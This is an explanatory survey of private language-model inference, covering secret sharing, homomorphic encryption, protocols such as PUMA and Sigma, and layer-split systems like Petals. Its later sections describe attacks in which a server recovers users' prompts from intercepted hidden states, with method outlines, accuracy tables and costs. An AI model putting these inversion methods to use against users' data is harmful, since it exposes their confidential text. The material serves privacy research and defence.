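# Splitting private language model inference between parties: what each party sees and whether it reveals the prompt

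## Parties, hidden states and what counts as a leak

Private inference means running a machine-learning model on someone's data without letting the people who run it learn that data. For a large language model, the data is mainly the prompt, the text a user submits. A user with enough hardware could keep the prompt private by running the model alone, but most users have far too little. Researchers have therefore proposed protocols in which several parties run the model together, each handling only part of the computation or a disguised version of it.

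A lawyer might want a summary of a confidential contract from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its 671 billion parameters (its "weights"). Pal (2025), in *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models*, estimates that the weights alone fill 1.3 terabytes of graphics memory at full precision, and that actual use might take double. That requires about 32 Nvidia H100 processors at some $25,000 each, or over $800,000 before networking. Companies rent out such hardware, but a company that runs the model in the ordinary way can read the contract. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK* (security researchers' abbreviation for a review, "systematization of knowledge"), describes the lawyer's choice as either exposing the document to a cloud operator or keeping it on the premises and using a weaker model.

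Multi-party protocols are meant to avoid that choice. How well they do so depends on what each party sees, which depends on what happens to a prompt inside the model.

### From prompt to next token

*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses the example prompt "What is currently the most populated city in Spain?" Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This prompt has ten, plus a start marker and an end marker, so it has N = 12 positions. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, which has 256,000 entries in Gemma-2-2B-IT, the small Google model used in the example.

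The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a list of d numbers, where d is in the thousands in current models. The embeddings form a matrix with N rows and d columns, one row per position. This matrix passes through a series of layers, typically 30 to 60, each of which outputs a new N by d matrix. A row of the matrix after a given layer is the hidden state for that position. "Hidden" means that the state is internal to the network, not that it is secret.

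Within a layer, only attention lets positions affect one another. The layer multiplies row i by three weight matrices to get three vectors, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It takes the dot product of qᵢ with the key kⱼ of each position j, scales the results, and applies softmax, which turns them into positive weights aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The output for position i is the sum of aᵢⱼvⱼ over the positions j, so the row for "city" can take in information from the row for "populated".

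The other steps process each row separately. Layer normalisation rescales the row, and the feed-forward step multiplies it by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as GELU to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A machine could do these steps for "Spain" without receiving the row for "city".

Chatbots run on decoder-only models, whose attention is causal, meaning that the sum for position i includes only positions j ≤ i. "Spain" is the tenth token of the example, so its hidden state depends only on the first ten tokens. The 2026 paper *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* formally defines the state at position t as a function of only the first t tokens.

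After the last layer, the model converts the final row into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text as position 13, and repeats the process. The answer's tokens therefore pass through the same layers as the prompt's, so a party that sees hidden states during generation also sees rows for the answer.

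Those rows retain the information in the text, because a transformer gives different hidden states for different prompts. This holds even though individual steps such as normalisation can send different inputs to the same output. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for all weight settings except some that have probability zero when training starts from random values, and proved that training preserves the property. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state.

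The hidden states thus uniquely determine the prompt, but finding it by trying every possible 12-token text would take about 10⁶⁵ runs of the model. The practical risk depends on whether a faster method exists.

### Who takes part and how they share the work

The three standard roles in the literature are the user, who has the prompt, the model owner, who has the weights, and the server, which has the hardware. One organisation often fills two of these roles. The usual cryptographic setting has two parties, a client with the text and a server that owns the model. Other designs separate the owner from the server, which must then learn neither the prompt nor the weights. With an open-weight model, the owner role is unnecessary. In Cascade, the protocol of Thomas and colleagues, every party knows the weights and only the prompt is secret. Some protocols add a helper, another server that supplies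 random numbers or does part of the calculation.

Designers have found four ways to divide the work.

In a **split by layers**, the user's machine computes the first few layers and a remote machine computes the rest, or a chain of machines computes a few layers each. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of eight privacy techniques, uses the distributed system Petals as its reference for this arrangement. Every handover in a chain has the same form, so *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) models any such system as a front-end participant and a back-end participant with one boundary between them. The back end holds the complete N by d matrix of hidden states at that boundary, in the clear. If the prompt includes a picture, the matrix also has rows for the pieces of the picture.

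Matrix multiplications take up most of the work in ordinary inference. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 systems, explains that under cryptography the nonlinear steps (softmax, GELU and layer normalisation) take up most of it instead. Some designs therefore split inference by operation. They protect the multiplications with cryptography and let one party compute the nonlinear steps in the clear, on values shuffled into a secret order. That party sees real values from inside the model but not their original order.

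With **secret sharing**, the parties split every value into random-looking numbers that reveal it only when added together. Each party computes on its own shares throughout inference, and those shares on their own carry no information about the prompt. This is the main form of multi-party computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic methods for computing a joint result from private inputs. Many protocols combine it with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot decrypt. The server then holds ciphertext where it would otherwise hold a share.

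Secret sharing protects only the values that are shared. The MPC demonstration in *LLM-Redactor* shares only the embedding lookup and runs the remaining layers on plain values. No single server sees the tokens, but the hidden states computed from them are in the clear.

**By position.** Only attention mixes rows, so different parties can process different rows. This is called token sharding. In Cascade, some parties do the row-by-row steps for a subset of the positions and send queries, keys and values to other parties, which compute pieces of the attention. A party holds true hidden states, but only for some of the positions. However, because of causal attention, the party holding the row for "Spain" has a vector that depends on all ten tokens up to that point, including nine whose rows may have gone to other parties.

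### Curious parties and colluding ones

A party's view is everything it receives or computes while the protocol runs. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on cryptographic proofs, lists the view's contents as the party's own input, its own random numbers, and every message it received. Whatever the party works out about the prompt must come from these and what it already knew.

Nearly all the protocols in this field assume semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol exactly but study their views to learn what they can. Lindell calls this a very weak adversary model. A party that deviates even slightly, say by choosing its random numbers non-randomly, may be able to break such a protocol completely. The protocol does protect against inadvertent leaks, so no readable copy of the contract ends up in the records of a company that broadly keeps its word. The lawyer might reasonably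 accept that if the worry is a curious administrator or a later theft of log files. If the company might rewrite its software to get at the contract, the lawyer needs a protocol secure against malicious parties, which requires considerably more computation and communication.

Non-collusion is the assumption that certain parties do not pool their views. It is a safe assumption between a client and a server, since the client has no reason to help expose its own prompt. With two or more servers, the privacy of the prompt depends on it. Two companies that each hold one share of every value can add their shares and read the prompt, and the cryptography does nothing to stop them. The lawyer has to rely on contracts, separate ownership and perhaps different jurisdictions. Das and colleagues point out that non-colluding helpers make the nonlinear steps more efficient, so two protocols with the same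 reported efficiency may offer quite different privacy guarantees.

### Proofs and failed attacks

"The server learns nothing" is hard to make precise, because the server may already know a good deal, for instance that the document is in English. Cryptographers define it using simulation. A simulator is a program that receives only the party's own input and output, which the party is entitled to know anyway. If the simulator can produce a fake view that no efficient test can tell from the real one, then the party learned nothing from the protocol that it could not have worked out from its own input and output.

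Lindell begins with plain encryption. The simulator does not know the message, so it encrypts a string of zeros of the same length and gives that to the adversary. If the adversary could learn more from the real ciphertext than from the fake one, it could tell the two apart, which a secure encryption scheme rules out.

*EncFormer* (2026) extends the argument to a whole transformer. Only the client has the decryption key. Where the protocol switches from encryption to secret shares, the client decrypts only numbers masked by a one-time random pad. Each component of the protocol has its own simulator, and the security proof for the whole protocol relies on these simulators. The proof assumes that the encryption scheme is secure and that the component protocols are secure against semi-honest parties.

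A protocol that gives one party the full hidden-state matrix of an open-weight model in the clear cannot be proved secure under the simulation test. The definition lets the tester know the prompt, so the tester can run the model on it and compare the resulting matrix with the one in the party's view. A simulator without the prompt cannot produce a match, because different prompts give different matrices, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved. The protocol fails the test even if nobody has a practical way to recover the prompt from the matrix.

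When a protocol has no security proof, its designers try the known attacks and report that these fail, or argue that there are too many possibilities to search. *PermLLM* (2024), which divides the work by operation, names "the non-standard security assumption used for random permutation" as its main limitation. Thomas and colleagues concede that Cascade lacks the rigorous guarantees of cryptographic MPC, and they support it with tests against published attacks. Independent tests are worth more, because these were run by the protocol's own designers.

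Papers in this area often call privacy "statistical" when it is supported by failed attacks rather than a proof. This can confuse readers, because in cryptography statistical security is a stronger promise that holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. "Empirical" is a safer label. A proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided its assumptions hold, whereas a failed attack is evidence only about that attack, run with that much effort against the models tested.

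People settle for the weaker kind because of model size. Das and colleagues found that the largest model anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, and that this maximum has stopped rising. The lawyer's model is about fifty times that size.

### The prompt, the answer and the weights

A protocol can keep one thing secret and leak another. Das and colleagues sort systems by whether they hide the client's input from the server (input privacy), the server's weights from the client (model privacy), or both (mutual privacy). In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026) set a stricter requirement, that no one but the client can read the prompt or the completion at any point. The lawyer needs this stricter version because a good summary of a contract reveals much of the contract.

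Partial recovery can do just as much harm. An attacker who gets only the names and the price has got what matters.

A server that computes the full list of next-token probabilities in the clear may have enough information to recover the prompt, even if it never sees a hidden state. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the result of Nikolaou and colleagues extends from hidden states to output probabilities, so that different prompts almost surely give different distributions. It also cites earlier work in which researchers trained systems that often recovered the input text from those probabilities.

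Under the usual definition of MPC, which *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) repeats, no party learns anything about the others' inputs beyond what the output reveals. This permits some disclosure, because the output can reveal something about the weights, and a user who asks enough questions will learn how the model behaves.

A protocol may also reveal whatever its designers declare public. *FESC* (2026), a two-party protocol for long texts, is unusually explicit about what this includes. A corrupted server learns nothing about the client's text except public facts such as message sizes, timing, whether the run aborted and the length of the sequence. Not all designers are this careful. According to Das and colleagues, some model such side information formally, some exclude it from their scope, and some leave it out without comment.

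The prompt's safety also depends on whether the weights are secret, because a party that has them can run the same model on texts of its choosing and compare the resulting hidden states with those it sees. The basic attack in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has the weights, that attention is causal, that different texts rarely share a hidden state, and that the attacker's run reproduces the original one. The last assumption holds only approximately because graphics processors round differently from run to run.

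For DeepSeek-R1, every server has this basis for comparison because the model's weights are public. For a proprietary model, outsiders lack it, but the company that owns the model has it. In the ordinary client-server arrangement, that company is the one the lawyer wants to keep the contract from.

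## Protocols in which no party sees a hidden state, up to 2024

Secret sharing lets two or three machines run a whole language model without any of them holding a hidden state. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers made this work for models with billions of parameters. It was slow, though, and many of the less strict protocols that followed were designed to run faster.

### Splitting a number in two

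Secret sharing uses a ring, a set of whole numbers that wraps around. In a ring of 16, the numbers run from 0 to 15, and 16 counts as 0. To share the number 11, the user draws a random number from the ring, say 6. One party gets 6 and the other gets 11 − 6 = 5.

The party with the 6 has learned nothing about the secret. If the secret had been 3, the other share would have been 13, because 6 + 13 = 19, which wraps round to 3. Each of the sixteen possible secrets fits exactly one value of the missing share, and the user was equally likely to draw 6 whatever the secret was. The same is true for the party with the 5. More computing power would not help either party, whereas encryption is safe only as long as some mathematical problem remains hard to solve.

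Hidden states contain fractions and negative numbers. To handle the fractions, protocols multiply each value by a power of two and round it. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) uses a ring of 2⁶⁴ numbers for most models and keeps 18 binary digits for the fraction, so 0.75 becomes 196,608. The upper half of the ring represents negative numbers. In the ring of 16, for example, 11 would represent −5.

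### Adding and multiplying shares

Suppose the two parties also hold 10 and 9 as shares of the number 3. To add the secrets 11 and 3, each party adds its own shares. The first gets 6 + 10 = 16, which is 0 modulo 16, and the second gets 5 + 9 = 14. These results add up to 14, the sum of the secrets, and the parties computed them without exchanging any messages.

Multiplication is harder because (6 + 5) × (10 + 9) includes products such as 6 × 9, whose two factors belong to different parties. Li, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *MPCFormer*, describe the standard solution, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991. Before the computation starts, someone prepares two random numbers a and b and their product c, and gives each party a share of all three. Let a = 4, b = 9 and c = 4 (36 wraps round to 4). The first party holds 15, 2 and 13 as its shares of a, b and c, and the second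 holds 5, 7 and 7. To multiply x = 11 by y = 3:

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The first gets 7 and 8, the second 0 and 2.
2. They exchange these results and add them. Both now know ε = x − a = 7 and δ = y − b = 10.
3. The first party computes c₁ + εb₁ + δa₁ + εδ = 247, which is 7 in the ring. The second computes c₂ + εb₂ + δa₂ = 106, which is 10.

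The new shares, 7 and 10, add up to 1, and 11 × 3 = 33 is also 1 in this ring. (Real rings are large enough that products do not wrap round.) The method works because xy = (a + ε)(b + δ) = ab + εb + δa + εδ. Both parties see ε = 7, but neither knows a, so x could still be anything. The parties can use each triple only once, because if the same a masked two values, the difference between the two opened numbers would equal the difference between the values.

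For matrices, the parties use random matrices in the same way. The triples can come from a dealer, which is a helper that never handles the data, or the two parties can make them with slower cryptography. Liu and Liu (2023), in *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt*, reject the dealer as impractical because nobody has settled how to design and certify one.

After each multiplication, the parties also have to shorten the result, because the product of two numbers with 18 fractional digits has 36. They can do this without sending anything if each party drops digits from its own share, as in CrypTen, the MPC software that Li and colleagues built on. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) points out that later research found this shortcut insecure, so CrypTen does not meet the standard definition of two-party security.

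PUMA avoids both triples and a dealer by using three servers. The user splits 11 into three shares, say 6, 9 and 12, which add up to 27, or 11 modulo 16. The first server gets 6 and 9, the second 9 and 12, and the third 12 and 6. Each server lacks one share, so its two shares leave every secret equally likely. Multiplying two secrets requires multiplying each share of one by each share of the other, and for every such pair, some server holds both shares. Each server adds up its portion of the products, masks the sum with a random number (the three masks cancel out), and sends it to one neighbour.

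### One layer, and what each party sees

In the two-party arrangement of Li and colleagues, the user has the prompt, the company has the weights, and a dealer supplies triples. The two machines compute a transformer layer as follows, where N is the number of positions and d is the length of a hidden state.

| Step | What the parties see in messages | What each party holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
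| Start of the layer | Nothing new | One share of the N by d hidden-state matrix |
| Queries, keys and values | The matrix and the weights, each minus a random matrix | One share each of the queries, keys and values |
| Scores (queries times keys) | Queries and keys, each minus a random matrix | One share of the N by N score matrix |
| Softmax | Masked inputs to many comparisons and multiplications | One share of the attention weights |
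| Weighted sum of the values | Attention weights and values, each minus a random matrix | One share of the attention output |
| Layer normalisation | Masked inputs to the mean, variance and inverse square root | One share of the rescaled matrix |
| Feed-forward step with GELU | Masked inputs to two matrix products and the GELU calculation | One share of the next N by d matrix |

The layer's output has the same form as its input, so the next layer can start immediately. Dong and colleagues call this their key invariant, and *Nimbus* (2024), a two-party protocol, relies on the same property to link any sequence of layers. The property also makes the security proof manageable, because the simulator described earlier, which has to fake a party's view without knowing the prompt, only needs to produce random numbers of the right size for each step.

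In ordinary inference, the model looks up each token's row in the embedding table, and a server that knew which row it had read would know the token. PUMA's servers instead compare the secret token number with every entry in the vocabulary, which produces a secret list of 0s with a single 1, and multiply the whole table by that list. For 128 tokens and the vocabulary of BERT-base, a small Google model for classifying text, this took 7.9 seconds on a local network. PUMA also computes some functions in pieces, with one formula for small inputs and another for large ones. Knowing which formula applied would reveal roughly how large the input was, so the servers compute every piece for every input and select the right one with a secret bit.

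### Homomorphic encryption for the matrix products

A client and a server need neither a dealer nor a third server if they use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products. As Liu and Liu describe it, the client holds one share x₀ of the hidden states, and the server holds the other share x₁ and the weights W.

1. The client encrypts x₀ and sends it.
2. The server multiplies the ciphertext by W, subtracts a random matrix s, and sends the result back, still encrypted.
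3. The client decrypts Wx₀ − s and keeps that as its new share.
4. The server computes Wx₁ in the clear, from its own data, and adds s. That is its share.

The two shares add up to Wx. The server has seen only a ciphertext, and the client only a matrix hidden behind s.

Attention requires an additional step because the queries and keys are both secret. Each party multiplies its own share of the queries by its own share of the keys. The parties run the encrypted routine twice to compute the two remaining products, each of which combines a client share with a server share. For softmax, GELU and layer normalisation, they return to secret shares and use oblivious transfer, which lets one party obtain one of several values from another without revealing which one it took.

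Liu and Liu measured the result on BERT-Tiny, which has only two layers, with inputs of 128 tokens. One run took 14 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes of traffic. The matrix products accounted for 3.75 seconds and 111 megabytes, and the nonlinear steps accounted for the rest, which was 73% of the time and 94% of the traffic.

### Why the nonlinear steps cost so much

Cryptographic protocols handle addition well and multiplication tolerably. According to Li and colleagues, CrypTen needs no rounds of messages for an addition, one for a multiplication and seven for a comparison. Every other function has to be built from these operations.

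According to *SecFormer* (2024), softmax has three difficult operations: the exponential, the division and the maximum. Software subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, to keep the numbers from overflowing. Finding that score is the hardest of the three, since the parties must compare entries in a knockout tournament, which takes nine stages for a row of 512 scores. The exponential takes several squarings, and the division takes an iterative approximation. GELU contains the error function, which CrypTen computes with a long series of multiplications, and layer normalisation contains an inverse square root.

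Inference also requires many of these operations. Gupta and colleagues count 131,072 softmaxes and 45 million evaluations of the activation function (SiLU, a relative of GELU) for one pass of a 128-token prompt through Llama2-7B, Meta's open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. A prompt twice as long needs twice as many softmaxes, each over twice as many scores.

Li and colleagues ran BERT-base on 512 tokens under CrypTen. Inference took 59.0 seconds, compared with less than one second in plaintext. Softmax required 50.3 gigabytes of traffic, GELU 14.8 and the matrix products 3.5. Sending the data for softmax and GELU took 74% of the total time.

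Other measurements mostly agree. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) reports that nonlinear layers take most of the run time in studies of both MPC and homomorphic encryption. Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, timed CrypTen on 512-token prompts. From their timings, the nonlinear share was 92% for GPT-2 and 73% for Llama2-7B, but 52% for Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model whose remaining steps took over 500 seconds. Three quarters to nine tenths is therefore a fair summary for the models that most papers test, but not for every model.

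### Cheaper functions, and what they do to accuracy

The obvious remedy is to replace the slow functions with faster ones. Li and colleagues replaced GELU with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5, which needs only one multiplication of secret values. The substitute is a crude fit, giving 0.5 at x = 0, where GELU is 0, and 1.5 at x = −4, where GELU is almost 0. In softmax, they replaced the exponential with (x + c)², which also removes the comparisons but keeps the division.

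A model with these substitutes performs badly, so they retrained it by knowledge distillation, which trains the altered model to reproduce the original's internal values. On film reviews from IMDb, the altered BERT-base scored 93.9% against the original's 94.1% and ran 5.3 times as fast. Without distillation it scored 87.3%. On GLUE, a set of language tests, the average fell from 82.8 to 80.3, and the model ran 2.2 times as fast. The losses varied by test, with the score for sentence similarity falling from 89.1 to 80.3.

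Retraining is an obstacle for anyone who wants a large general-purpose model. A model distilled for film reviews is of little use to the lawyer, and Pal notes that retraining takes a great deal of computing and that the training data is hard to choose.

PUMA was designed to run downloaded models unchanged. It replaces GELU with four pieces: zero below −4, a cubic polynomial from −4 to −1.95, a polynomial of degree six from there to 3, and x itself above 3. The mean error is below 0.003. For the exponential, Dong and colleagues use (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings, and return zero for anything below −14, where the true value is too small for the ring to represent. Because every entry in a softmax row has the same denominator, they compute its reciprocal once and multiply each entry by it instead of dividing. PUMA was still slow, but it was about as accurate as the original model. On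 50 samples of text, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 14.53 under PUMA and 14.59 without it.

*Nimbus* fits its pieces to the inputs that occur in each layer. According to Pal, it runs at about three times the speed of PUMA, but the pieces must be refitted for each new model.

### Sigma and the cost of preparation

Gupta and colleagues kept the functions accurate and changed the cryptography. They used function secret sharing, which splits a function between the parties as well as the data. Suppose the secret value is 11 and the dealer chooses the random mask 9. Both parties see the masked value, 11 + 9 = 20, which is 4 modulo 16. The dealer also prepares a pair of keys for the next operation, adjusted for the mask. Each party applies its key to the 4 and gets a share of the correct result, hidden under a new mask. The parties exchange these shares,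 and both see the next masked value.

Sigma replaces much of the communication between the parties with work that each does on its own, which suits graphics processors. It computes GELU as the much simpler function ReLU (x if positive, otherwise zero) minus a small correction, which the parties look up in a secret table of 256 entries. Llama2-7B answered 69.9% of a set of word-prediction questions correctly under Sigma and 70.2% without it.

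The drawback is that the dealer must make and deliver new keys for every query. Zhao and Fang measured Sigma's keys for GPT-2 at 6.8 gigabytes for a 64-token prompt and 256 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens, although GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters.

### The measured costs

Designers in 2023 and 2024 looked for other approaches because of these figures, which protocols from 2026 have improved on.

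| Protocol | Parties | Model and prompt | Machines and network | Time for one pass | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, original functions | User, company, dealer | BERT-base, 512 tokens | Two cloud machines, one V100 GPU each, 10 Gb/s | 59 s | About 69 GB |
| Li and colleagues, cheaper functions | Same | Same | Same | About 11 s | Not given |
| Dong and colleagues | Three servers | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | 128 virtual CPUs and 1 TB of memory each, 20 Gb/s, 0.15 ms delay | 200 s | 1.8 GB |
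| Gupta and colleagues | Two parties, dealer | Llama2-7B, 128 tokens | One A6000 GPU each, 9.4 Gb/s, 0.05 ms delay | 23 s, without the keys | 12 GB |
| Gupta and colleagues | Same | Llama2-13B, 128 tokens | Same | 38 s, without the keys | 19 GB |

The PUMA prompt is shorter than the question about Spain's most populated city. A second output token took another 164 seconds, so at that rate a 100-token answer would take about four and a half hours.

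All these tests ran on fast connections. When Gupta and colleagues slowed the link to 305 megabits per second with a 60-millisecond delay, roughly what two distant companies might have, Llama2-7B took 5.7 minutes and Llama2-13B took 8.3 minutes.

Ranking the protocols by the time column is misleading because Sigma's time excludes the delivery of its keys. For BERT-base and 128 tokens, Dong and colleagues calculate that this delivery would add 53 seconds on their local network and over eleven minutes on their slower one. With it included, they consider PUMA almost twice as fast as Sigma. Gupta and colleagues treat this as work the dealer can do before the query arrives, and they report that Sigma beats CrypTen even with preparation included. Both ways of counting are valid, but they suit different uses. Keys for a user who asks one question a day can be delivered overnight, while a busy service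 needs them delivered all day. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable.

PUMA is fast partly because its users trust three servers not to collude. BumbleBee, a protocol with only a client and a server, needed more than 13 minutes to generate one token from an eight-token prompt, according to Dong and colleagues. PUMA did the same task in about a quarter of that time.

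Even Sigma's 23 seconds is far slower than the 0.37 seconds that Gupta and colleagues report for ordinary inference on the 7-billion-parameter model. The lawyer's case would take longer, because the contract has thousands of tokens and the model is far larger. The nonlinear steps cause most of the delay, and one way to reduce it is to let one party compute them in the clear. THE-X, an early system, replaced every nonlinear function with ReLU and had the client compute it on the real values. This didn't expose the prompt to anyone else, but Liu and Liu warn that the values could reveal the company's weights to the client. Later designs shuffled the values and had a server compute the nonlinear functions instead.

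### What the parties still learn

The parties know the length of the prompt, because each holds a share with N rows. Das and colleagues list the batch size, the token count and the volume of traffic among the things a system can leak even when inputs and weights are encrypted. During generation the machines repeat the process for every token, so they can also estimate the number of words in the answer. Padding every prompt to a fixed length hides the exact number, but the parties must then process the empty positions too. This adds a lot of computation, because the work for softmax grows as the square of the length. Under Sigma, GPT-2 took 0.9 seconds for 64 tokens and 21 seconds for 1,024.

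The structure of the model is usually public as well. PUMA hides the weights but not the number or size of the layers.

Whoever receives the output sees all of it. In PUMA, the three servers send their shares of the result to the client, who adds them up, and the servers learn nothing about the answer. This is a design choice, since two-party computation as Li and colleagues define it allows both parties to know the result. A client might also try to reconstruct the weights from the outputs. Gupta and colleagues set this risk aside as a separate problem and say that such attacks are known only for very simple networks. Dong and colleagues also exclude attacks that use the results.

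Any two of PUMA's servers hold all three shares between them, so if they collude they can rebuild the token numbers, every hidden state and the weights. Dong and colleagues suggest hosting the servers with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and think it reasonable to assume that such large companies would not collude against a client.

A dealer is just as dangerous, although it receives no data. In the multiplication above, both parties saw ε = 7, and the dealer knew that a = 4. If the dealer tells the company a, the company can add the two numbers to get the user's secret, 11. In Sigma, the dealer knows the mask on every value in the computation.

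## Dividing the model by layers and passing on hidden states in the clear, 2022 to 2026

Most of the delay in the cryptographic protocols disappears if the parties exchange values in the clear. The simplest way to do this is to split the model by layers and have each party pass its hidden states to the next. Researchers first split large language models this way to share hardware, and only later measured what the hidden states reveal.

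### Petals and what its workers see

*PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets volunteers pool their graphics cards over the internet to run BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM needs 352 gigabytes of graphics memory, which takes 44 gaming cards with 8 gigabytes each, or 22 if the weights are stored in half the space. The system was meant to give researchers without expensive hardware access to the largest models, and privacy was not a design goal.

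A session works as follows:

1. The user's machine, the client, stores the embedding table and looks up the prompt's tokens in it.
2. The client chooses a chain of servers that together hold every layer, and sends the embeddings to the first.
3. Each server runs a block of consecutive layers, and its output becomes the next server's input.
4. The client picks the next token from the final hidden states and sends its embedding through the same chain.

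The servers keep the attention keys and values from earlier steps, so each new token adds only one row to the traffic. If a server goes offline, the client sends all its earlier inputs to a replacement, so one more stranger holds them.

| Participant | What it receives | What this gives away without any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The prompt and the final hidden states | Everything, but the client is the user |
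| First server | The embedding of every token | The whole prompt |
| Middle server | The hidden states of every position after some earlier layer | The length of the prompt and the answer |
| Last server | The same, and it computes the final hidden states | The scores for each next token, and so most of the answer |

The first server can look up the tokens in the public embedding table. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, left this case out of their experiments because they considered it trivial. They also note that some developers of such systems, including those of Petals, acknowledge a privacy risk but have not measured it.

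In return, users got a usable speed. BLOOM produced 0.83 tokens per second across 14 personal and university machines in Europe and North America, while a single data-centre card that had to fetch the layers from ordinary memory one at a time reached at most 0.18. The distributed speed hardly changed when the text grew from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

### Why deep layers seemed safe

A server in the middle of the chain has no table that matches the hidden states it receives to words. Many people assumed that this was enough to protect the prompt, at least after many layers, because by then the model has turned words into abstract features.

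Some evidence supported the assumption. Researchers had found that images became harder to reconstruct from the internal values of an image-recognition network at deeper layers. Older attacks on text also failed on modern models. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, took a 2020 method that had worked on small models such as BERT and ran it on Llama-2-7B. It recovered no correct tokens from the hidden states after only the second layer.

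Image classifiers usually get narrower with depth and so discard information, whereas a transformer keeps the same width d in every layer. Dong, Meng and colleagues suspect that this is why their attacks succeeded. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that hidden states determine the prompt, so the text is not lost. Recovering it might still take too much computation to be practical, and three studies have tested that.

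### An attacker who joins the network

Luo and colleagues set up a local copy of Petals and considered an attacker that follows the protocol and takes part as both a client and a server. The attacker does not know the weights of the layers that others run, but it can submit its own prompts and see the hidden states that arrive at its server. This gives it examples of hidden states whose tokens it knows.

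The attack works because a hidden state depends mostly on the token at its own position. Luo and colleagues compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence using "cat" instead. After the first layer of GPT-2 and of Llama-3.2, the vectors for "dog" and "cat" were far apart, but those for each later word were almost the same, even though causal attention lets the changed word influence them. Hidden states for the same token, such as "the", therefore lie close together whatever came before it. An attacker with enough examples can train a small classifier to identify each token from its vector. The classifier treats every position separately, so long prompts are no harder than short ones and a mistake at one position does not cause errors at the next.

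They tested three attackers on Phi-3.5, Llama-3.2, GPT-2 and BERT, which have between 335 million and 3.8 billion parameters.

The first attacker could submit unlimited prompts and had text of the same kind as the victim's. It correctly identified more than 90% of the tokens at every depth tested in all four models.

The second also had unlimited prompts, but its text was of a different kind from the prompts it was trying to recover. A classifier trained on Wikipedia got 98% of the tokens right on other Wikipedia text at layer 32 of GPT-2, but only 61% on a set of questions, largely because a quarter of the tokens in the questions had never come up in training. Luo and colleagues then submitted artificial sequences containing the missing tokens, which typically raised accuracy by about 20 points.

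The third had no text and could make only a small number of queries, in the strictest case one token for each entry in the vocabulary. It labelled the vectors it was sure of, trained on those, and used a public language model to guess the rest from context.

| Attacker and test text | Model | After the first layer | Around the middle | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attacker, prompts with names and dates | Phi-3.5 | 97% | 84% | 81% |
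| | Llama-3.2 | 92% | 89% | 81% |
| Third attacker, smallest allowance, Wikipedia | Phi-3.5 | 92% | 40% | 14% |
| | Llama-3.2 | 87% | 51% | 13% |
| Third attacker, 16 times the allowance, Wikipedia | Phi-3.5 | 100% | 60% | 31% |
| | Llama-3.2 | 95% | 70% | 33% |

Depth therefore protects against an attacker with few examples, but much less against one with many, and Petals sets no limit on queries. Even where a service charges for queries, the attacks cost little. At the prices Google charged for Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024, the second attack on Phi-3.5 would have cost about $91, and the cheapest version of the third would have cost four cents.

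Accuracy figures in the middle of this range can understate the leak. At 53% accuracy, the third attacker's reconstruction of a question about the Yugoslav national anthem turned "Slavs" into "Slaves" and got several capital letters wrong, but the subject was still clear. Luo and colleagues regard anything above 40% as enough to reveal the key concepts. On the prompts with personal details, the second attacker recovered a full name and an entry resembling a date of birth exactly from the last layer of Llama-3.2. Two earlier methods recovered the general topic of the same examples but not the name.

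These models are all small by current standards, and none has more than 36 layers. Luo and colleagues saw the same clusters in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and expect the attacks to work on it, but they did not test this.

### Long prompts from the middle of the model

Dong, Meng and colleagues studied larger models and assumed that their main attacker had the weights. This assumption fits open-weight models, because any server can download the layers that the user runs.

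An attacker who has the weights needs no example texts. It starts from made-up input embeddings, runs them through the early layers, and compares the result with the hidden states it received. It repeatedly adjusts the embeddings to reduce the difference, then replaces each one with the nearest real token. In deep layers the adjustments become unstable, so the attacker steadies them by searching over combinations of a few thousand basic directions in the embedding table.

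The test on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, used 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. The token score below is an F1 score, with a maximum of 100. It combines the share of recovered tokens that belong to the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that were recovered.

| Hidden states taken after layer | 2 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | 88 | 83 | 69 | 75 | 56 |
| Prompts recovered word for word | 53% | 48% | 32% | 27% | 4% |

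Recovery generally gets worse with depth, but the token score is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. Dong, Meng and colleagues think this is because the search stopped improving too early at layer 16.

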